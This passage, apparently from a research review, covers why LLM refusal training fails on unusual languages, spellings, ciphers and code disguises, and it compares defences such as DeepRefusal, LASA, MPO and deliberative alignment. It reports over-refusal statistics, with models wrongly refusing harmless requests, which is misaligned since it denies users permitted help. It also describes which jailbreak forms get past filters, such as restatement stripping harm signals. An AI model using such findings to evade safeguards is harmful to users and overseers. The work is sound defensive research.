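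The threshold model from the comparison of the three explanations leads to the same conclusion. In it, a language model refuses a request when the request's harmfulness score plus an offset for its form is above 6. Suppose harmful requests in a well-understood language score 8 and harmless ones score 2. Any offset above −2 and no higher than 4 gives the right decision for both. Harmful examples push the offset above −2, but only harmless examples can stop it from passing 4. If the language model barely understands the language and the scores are 4 and 3, the offset must be above 2 and no higher than 3. Even balanced training has little room for error there, which may partly explain why Shen and colleagues' training achieved so little in the weakest languages.

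The partner should also have a similar topic and wording, or the model can learn another shortcut. If every harmful Swahili example mentions weapons and every harmless one is about cooking, the model may learn to refuse questions about weapons. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) addresses this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones that reverse the intention, and reports less over-refusal and better resistance to attacks. If the harmful examples include a template or an instruction to decode, their partners need the same one.

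Harmless examples in the training data seem to help even with forms of text that developers didn't have in mind. Tülu 3's training data include harmless requests chosen to contrast with harmful ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model refused 45% of plain harmless requests after supervised training and 16% at the end of training. It refused 79% of harmless requests in lookalike letters after supervised training and still refused 48% at the end. Its refusals of harmful requests in lookalike letters barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement on altered text came from fewer wrongful refusals.

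A developer who adds only harmful encoded requests to the safety data could end up with a model that refuses every encoded request, and standard tests would miss the problem. Zhang and colleagues searched the papers for two widely used over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, and found no mention of ciphers or encodings in either. The model could therefore score well on both, and on a benchmark of encoded attacks.

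### How many combinations there are

Suppose a developer wants safety data for every combination of 20 languages, five spelling styles and four encodings, including English, standard spelling and plain text. That makes 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations. With 500 pairs of harmful and harmless requests per combination, the developer needs 400,000 prompts. That is more than four times the number of safety prompts in the supervised training of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

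| Changes from plain, standard English | Combinations | Pairs at 500 each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 |
| One | 26 | 13,000 |
| Two | 145 | 72,500 |
| Three | 228 | 114,000 |
| Total | 400 | 200,000 |

Covering plain English and each change on its own takes only 13,500 pairs, about 7% of the total. That would be enough if a model that had learned to handle Swahili and misspelling separately could also handle misspelled Swahili. There is encouraging evidence of this kind of transfer between European languages, but little evidence of it elsewhere. A sensible compromise would be to cover each change on its own, add a sample of the combinations, and keep the remaining combinations for testing.

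The number of pairs per combination is also a guess. Aziz and colleagues calibrated a classifier with only 32 examples of each kind per language, but retraining the model itself may take more. Computers can produce misspellings and encodings with almost no human effort, so most of the work is checking the pairs. At one minute per pair, checking 200,000 pairs would take over 3,300 hours, and many checkers would need to be fluent in languages for which reviewers are hard to find. Adding a fourth kind of change with three levels, such as emoji use, would triple the total.

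Developers can also wait for new forms to appear and then respond. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this with filters that check a request before the model sees it. The researchers automatically generated many variants from a few examples of each new attack, then retrained the filter on these variants and harmless requests. Of the five methods they compared, this one reduced attacks the most, worked best on unseen variants and affected harmless requests the least. The first users of a new form are still unprotected, including people who get a harmful reply by accident.

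### Converting the input to plain text

A different approach is to turn every request into plain text before checking it. A program corrects the spelling, translates the language or decodes the cipher, and an ordinary safety filter then checks the result. The filter needs training only on plain text. Requests with unusual token splits are easy to convert, because the developer only has to split the text again in the normal way.

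Translating text into English before classifying it can work well. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study of toxic content in which this method did better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. But they also describe a study in which safety systems missed harms whose meaning had changed in translation.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested conversion on a wider range of forms, using two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that accept both text and images. The model first restated each request in plain language, and a separate filter read the restatement. If the filter let it through, the model answered the original request. They put each of 100 harmful requests into 11 forms, five in text and six in images, and counted a request as answered if any of the 11 got a harmful answer. They also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous.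 The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two of the five filters.

| Filter | Text the filter checks | Harmful requests answered in at least one form | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard | Original | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard | Restated | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard | Restated and before restating | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 66% | 29.0% |
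| Llama Guard 3 | Restated | 78% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Restated and before restating | 49% | 35.5% |

Restating the request helped WildGuard a little and made Llama Guard 3 worse. Harmful requests disguised as computer code accounted for much of the decline. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these in their original form but only 21% after the model had restated them, because the restatement removed the signs of harm that the filter relied on. Checking both versions worked better but wrongly refused more harmless requests. None of the 30 combinations of model, filter and method reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless ones.

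These results are probably too pessimistic for unusual text alone, because the harmless requests were chosen to be difficult and more than half of the harmful forms used images. Restating harmless text requests lowered WildGuard's refusal rate from 79% to 68%, and the increase in the table came from images. The 7-billion-parameter decoder was also weak, although one ten times larger did not remove the trade-off in the part of the test that the researchers repeated. Conversion took 1.9 times as long as using the filter alone and required 2.2 times as many calls to the model.

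Converting unusual text into ordinary text saves developers from writing safety examples for every form of it, but the converter has to read each form at least as well as the model it protects. Wei and colleagues called for this kind of match, which they termed safety-capability parity.

### Removing dangerous material from pretraining

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model that never learned how to make a weapon cannot explain it in any language or spelling, even if its refusal training fails. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million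 tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool.

Filtering is probably less suitable where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as they do in computer security. A model that programs well may be able to reconstruct much of the information about cyberattacks that a filter removed, and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are harder to correct than mistakes in safety data. If developers remove too little or too much text, they may have to repeat some or all of pretraining, whereas they can add new refusal examples in a comparatively short final stage. The filter also has to recognize dangerous text in every language in the pretraining data, so one that works poorly in Hausa could miss dangerous Hausa text. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from writing a threatening letter or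 a fraudulent email, because these require no special knowledge beyond how to write letters and emails.

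## Training refusal to follow meaning

Safety data cannot include every way of writing a request. Some researchers have therefore tried to change what a model learns from each example, so that it also refuses requests written in forms the data left out. Each method is based on an explanation of why refusal fails, but it can succeed even if that explanation is wrong, because anything that made a model more likely to refuse would lower the attack success rate in every language and spelling.

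### Replies that start badly and recover

To remedy shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Half of the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100, so the text may switch to an apology in the middle of a dangerous instruction.

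To keep the model helpful, the researchers added harmless requests x′ and used the model's own earlier replies y′ as the sample answers. Training minimized the average of

0.2 × [−log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × [−log π(y′ | x′)].

After this training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies 2.8% of the time when the researchers supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, down from 42.1%. With 40 tokens, the rate was 4.5%. The training helped less against optimized text at the end of the request, where the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model also became slightly less helpful, as its share of wins against an older OpenAI model on everyday tasks fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

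None of these tests changed the spelling or language of a request. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, came closer by testing recovery examples on requests disguised as computer code, a form the training did not include. They also introduced DeepRefusal, a method that combines recovery examples with changes to the model's activations during training.

DeepRefusal begins with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds. During training, the software removes this direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions, and the model has to produce the refusal anyway. If r is the refusal direction with a length of 1, each affected activation h becomes

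h′ = h − (r · h) r.

The software picks each layer, and each position within a picked layer, with a probability of 0.5, so it removes the direction in about a quarter of the possible places. The idea is that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, so a model trained without it will learn to refuse in other ways. The training data contained 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 prompts from two over-refusal tests.

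The researchers tested the two components separately on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | Request disguised as code |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Ordinary refusal examples | 82.7 | 58.8 |
| Recovery examples | 3.0 | 46.7 |
| Refusal direction removed, no recovery examples | 83.7 | 5.2 |
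| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Recovery examples almost eliminated the failures that a harmful opening causes, but they helped little more than ordinary refusal examples against requests disguised as code. Removing the refusal direction had the opposite effect. In Gemma 7B, the failure rate for code was 73.9% with either kind of example, and in Mistral 7B it was higher with recovery examples (92.5%) than with ordinary ones (77.5%).

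A model that has learned to recover from a harmful opening in its reply can still answer a disguised request. To recover, it has to detect that the reply is harmful, and Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stays weaker when a request is disguised as code. Replies to disguised requests may also look unlike the harmful openings in the recovery examples, in which case the training would not cover them.

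Optimized text got answers to 50% of requests after training with either component alone, but to only 2% after training with both. This suggests that such attacks can use whichever weakness remains after training. However, the diagnosis behind the second component did not apply equally well to every model. Mistral still answered 73.5% of the code requests after the full DeepRefusal training.

Xie and colleagues also tested 440 translated requests in each of five languages, including Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, with no training specific to those languages. The original Llama 3 answered between 20% and 29% of them, depending on the language. After DeepRefusal, it answered at most three of the 440 in any language. The researchers compared this only with the original model, so ordinary English refusal examples might have worked nearly as well, as they did in Krasnodębska and colleagues' study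 of European languages.

Such low rates may also mean that the model refuses too much, because the requests came from SORRY-Bench, which includes subjects that some developers allow. On harmless English requests chosen to sound dangerous, Llama 3 refused 29.0% after DeepRefusal, 20.0% after training with recovery examples and 39.5% after ordinary refusal training. The comparison leaves out the original model, so it doesn't show how much over-refusal the training added. The training data also included other prompts from the same two tests, which probably lowered these refusal rates.

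Removing the direction with a lower probability may give a better balance between refusing the code requests and answering the harmless ones. At a probability of 0.3, Llama 3 answered 0.8% of the code requests and refused 23.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 49.5% of the harmless ones at a probability of 1. At the standard setting of 0.5, its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 and its mathematics score from 75.4% to 72.4%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data also lowered these scores, to 6.27 and 70.5%, so removing the direction was not the only cause.

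### Reading harm from the middle layers

LASA, the method that Yang and colleagues tested on emoji, is based on the assumption of mismatched generalization. The researchers therefore looked for the layer where activations depend most on a request's meaning and least on its language.

For each layer, they calculated two silhouette scores. One measured how well translations of the same request clustered together, and the other measured how well requests in the same language did. They chose the layer where the score for meaning exceeded the score for language by the most. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 14 of 32, within the range where Aswal and Jaiswal's probes could recognize respelled harmful requests. Earlier and later layers mostly grouped requests by language.

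The researchers then trained a small classifier to label requests as harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer. If the label is "harmful", the software turns it into a written instruction to refuse in the user's language, which the model reads before it replies. They also trained the model further to follow this instruction.

The safety training was only in English, Chinese and Korean, and the tests included seven other languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered in four of them. ORPO is a form of preference training, and MPO is a method for matching behaviour across languages.

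| Training | Thai | Javanese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 17 | 26 | 52 | 86 |
| Supervised refusals | 2 | 9 | 16 | 67 |
| ORPO | 0 | 1 | 14 | 56 |
| MPO | 6 | 9 | 32 | 72 |
| LASA | 4 | 6 | 16 | 25 |

Ordinary training in three languages removed most harmful answers in Thai, Javanese and Bengali, and LASA did no better there than ORPO. LASA's advantage in this test came almost entirely from Swahili. The percentages imply about 100 requests per language, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the Swahili difference between 56% and 25% is too large to be chance. In a second set of requests, LASA again did best in Swahili and also had a clear lead in Bengali.

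LASA had no such advantage over ORPO with emoji. When the emoji closely matched the original words, attacks succeeded 3% of the time with either method. When the emoji conveyed the meaning indirectly, attacks succeeded 11% of the time with LASA and 4% with ORPO. A harmful meaning that takes several steps to work out may not yet be present in the layer that the classifier reads.

The choice of layer mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate across languages was 2.8% with the classifier at the chosen layer, 8.0% with it at the last layer, and 4.4% for the best method without a classifier. This is good evidence that the middle layers hold information about harm in a form that several languages share, and it fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that models can detect harm in a language without refusing.

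It is weaker evidence that the model itself has learned to refuse by meaning, because a separate classifier makes the judgment and passes it on in plain words. The model no longer has to turn its own representation of harm in Swahili into a refusal, the step that seemed to fail.

The classifier also needs a model that understands the language. Across the Qwen2.5 models, its accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general knowledge score in Swahili and then levelled off. Yang and colleagues fitted the curve

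accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−bm)),

where m is the knowledge score and a, b and c are constants. The fit was very close (R² = 0.988), but a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit the few model sizes available. The general pattern is plausible, and it implies that LASA would help least in the languages that a model barely understands.

Average scores on general tests stayed about the same or rose slightly after the training. The tables of safety results cover only harmful requests, so they would not show whether the classifier also labelled many harmless Swahili requests as harmful. Each such mistake would probably cause a wrongful refusal, because the inserted text tells the model to refuse. The researchers also left out requests that a model could safely answer in part, which OpenAI's safe completions try to handle.

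### Copying the response to the plain version

Another approach uses the model's own response to a plain request as the target for the altered version. Aswal and Jaiswal did this for respelled requests when they retrained a model's later layers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, did it for languages. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.)

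Their method compares how probable a safe reply r and a harmful reply h are after the same request x. The reward gap is

G = (1/|r|) log π(r | x) − (1/|h|) log π(h | x),

where |r| and |h| are the numbers of tokens in the replies. Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and a longer text has a lower total probability.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. This means the tokens of the safe reply were typically about e^1.58 ≈ 4.9 times as probable as those of the harmful reply in English, but only 1.04 times as probable in Bengali. The model answered 9% of the harmful requests in English and 55% in Bengali. However, the gap only roughly tracks how often a model answers harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali, yet it answered 98% of the harmful requests in Swahili and 69%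 in Bengali.

The researchers took 100 English requests, each with a safe and a harmful reply, and translated them into six languages with Google Translate. This gave them 700 training pairs. MPO minimizes

(βG − G₀)² + ‖a − a₀‖²,

where G is the gap in the other language and G₀ is the original model's gap for the same pair in English. The constant β sets the scale. In the second term, a and a₀ are the new and original activations at the end of the English request, and keeping them close protects the model's abilities in English.

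On one set of harmful requests in six languages, including English, MPO lowered Llama's average attack success rate from 31.9% to 6.0%. The best of the other methods, trained on the same pairs, lowered it to 11.5%. In Swahili, the rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8% with MPO but was 39.4% after supervised training. With MPO, general knowledge scores fell by less than one point, and mathematics scores in the six other languages rose from 40.1% to 44.7%.

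Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the quality of the English signal, since machine translations into low-resource languages contain many errors. MPO still uses those translations, but English determines how strongly the model should prefer the safe reply. Copying the text of another model's refusals can instead make a model less safe, as in the o1-mini experiment described earlier. According to *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, that experiment used about 28,000 multilingual prompts, 40 times as many examples as MPO.

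MPO's results do not fully fit the idea that it transfers English behaviour to other languages. Llama's rate in English also fell, from 14.6% to 2.2%, and the rate in every other language ended below the original 14.6%. If the other languages had only caught up with English, their rates should have levelled off near 14.6%. One possible reason is that the formula's first term is zero when G = G₀/β, so if β is less than 1, training pushes the gap above the one the original model had in English. The model may also have become more likely to refuse in general. The tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation might not show this, because they were not designed to measure refusals of harmless requests.

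Requests that mix several languages were the closest the study came to testing an unseen form, since each training pair was a translation into one language. Llama's rate on these requests fell from 18.1% to 1.6%, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 4.8% to 1.9%. These drops are encouraging for developers who cannot write examples for every combination of changes, although the models may have trained separately on many of the languages in the mix.

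MPO worked less well in languages outside the training data. After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen with MPO in English, Chinese and Korean, the model still answered 72% of harmful requests in Swahili, slightly more than after supervised training in the same three languages. MPO therefore seems to make better use of examples in a language but still need them.

### Reasoning about the request

A reasoning model could restate an unusual request in plain language before judging it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train models to apply a safety policy as they reason. OpenAI attributed many failures to models having to reply at once and having to work out the rules from large numbers of labelled examples without seeing the rules.

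The training starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. Developers give it a request with the relevant part of the safety policy, and the model writes its reasoning and a reply. A second model with access to the policy filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it. Reinforcement learning follows, and the model that scores the replies also has access to the policy.

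OpenAI's main example is a request in a letter-rotation cipher. In its reasoning, the model o1 decoded the message, identified it as a request for help avoiding the police, considered the policy and refused. The method should work this way on unusual text, but one example doesn't show how often it does. OpenAI's announcement also reports that the training carried over well to unfamiliar safety situations, but it doesn't give separate results for languages or encodings absent from the training data.

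In the published comparison, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. A general tendency to refuse more often is unlikely to explain both results. But o1 was also more capable and spent longer on each reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching it the policy. The blogger Zvi adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that these tests used jailbreaks designed for models without such training.

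Later studies give reasons for caution. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, described earlier, suggest that a model's reasoning does not always control whether it refuses. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model and proposes a correction applied while the model is running. If that attribution is right, the base model's unsafe behaviour can persist after the model is trained to reason about safety.

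BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* points out that reasoning models often reason in the language of the prompt, so a model taught safety reasoning only in English may not apply it when reasoning in Swahili. The post suggests translating the reasoning in the training examples as well as the requests, but calls its explanation an interpretation, not a proof.

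### Writing a decision first

The most detailed evidence about reasoning before a reply comes from SHALLOWDEFEND. Ma and colleagues accept that the start of a reply has an outsized influence and use that influence for defence. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply.

The researchers trained the model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, each several messages long. In the simpler version of the method, the model earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches the conversation's known type and it then writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and then stopping. Training does not require a grading model.

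The table shows the results for this version. The first column of figures gives the average percentage of safe replies across five sets of harmful conversations. The other two give the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused in two tests, XSTest and XSB.

| Model | Safe replies | Refused in XSTest | Refused in XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| With the format, no training | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
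| With the format and training | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| With the format, no training | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| With the format and training | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

Asking for an assessment and a decision helped Qwen considerably even without training, but Llama only a little. Training brought both models above 90%, but each then refused more than half of the harmless requests on XSB. Scores on six general tests barely changed, but those tests bypassed the chat format, so the model never wrote its assessment or decision. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the method affects performance in normal use.

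The decision mattered more than the assessment. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision from a version of the method that used a grading model, safety fell on every set of conversations. Removing the assessment did less damage and mainly increased over-refusal. When they overwrote the decision with "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even in a model without the training.

These interventions are good evidence that a few early words can control the whole reply, as shallow safety alignment predicts, but not that unusual text gets past refusal training by changing those words. Three of the five test sets used kinds of attack that were absent from the training, but these attacks spread a request over several messages and did not use unusual spelling or languages. Llama gave safe replies only 58.5% of the time on one of these three sets, which people had written by hand.

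In a test on unusual text, the written assessment would show whether the model had understood the request before deciding whether to refuse.

### A test on forms held out of training

To find out whether refusal follows meaning, researchers need to train a model on some forms of text and test it on forms left out of training. The LASA experiments do this for seven languages and emoji, and the DeepRefusal experiments do it for code and five languages. A fuller test would also include misspellings and ciphers, pair every harmful request with a harmless one in the same form, and check that the model understands both.

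The harmless requests are essential because a method can raise refusal in several ways. In this invented example, models trained with three different methods refuse the same share of harmful requests written in a form that none of the methods used in training.

| What the model has learned | Harmful, held-out form | Harmless, held-out form | Harmless, plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse by meaning | 90% | 5% | 5% |
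| To refuse text that looks unusual | 90% | 85% | 5% |
| To refuse more of everything | 90% | 40% | 30% |

The three would score equally in a study that reported results only for harmful requests. Adding a standard over-refusal test in plain English would still not reveal the problem in the second row.

The methods should start from the same model and use the same requests and number of examples. Otherwise, one method could perform better because it had more data. The comparison should include ordinary refusal training in plain English, which carried over surprisingly well in several studies, and the broader safety data that developers would use instead. The starting model should have public training data and no earlier safety training, so that the held-out forms are new to it.

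Researchers could repeat the training with a different form held out each time, because some forms are much closer to each other than others. Training on Spanish may carry over easily to Italian, while training on one cipher may not help at all with emoji. With six forms and five methods, this would take 30 training runs. DeepRefusal took about 45 minutes per model on one processor, so 30 runs of that length would take less than a day. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning methods would probably take much longer.

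The test sets would have to be larger than many current ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 430 requests per method in each form.

The pattern of results would also test the diagnoses, since the three explanations predict that their repairs will help with different forms.
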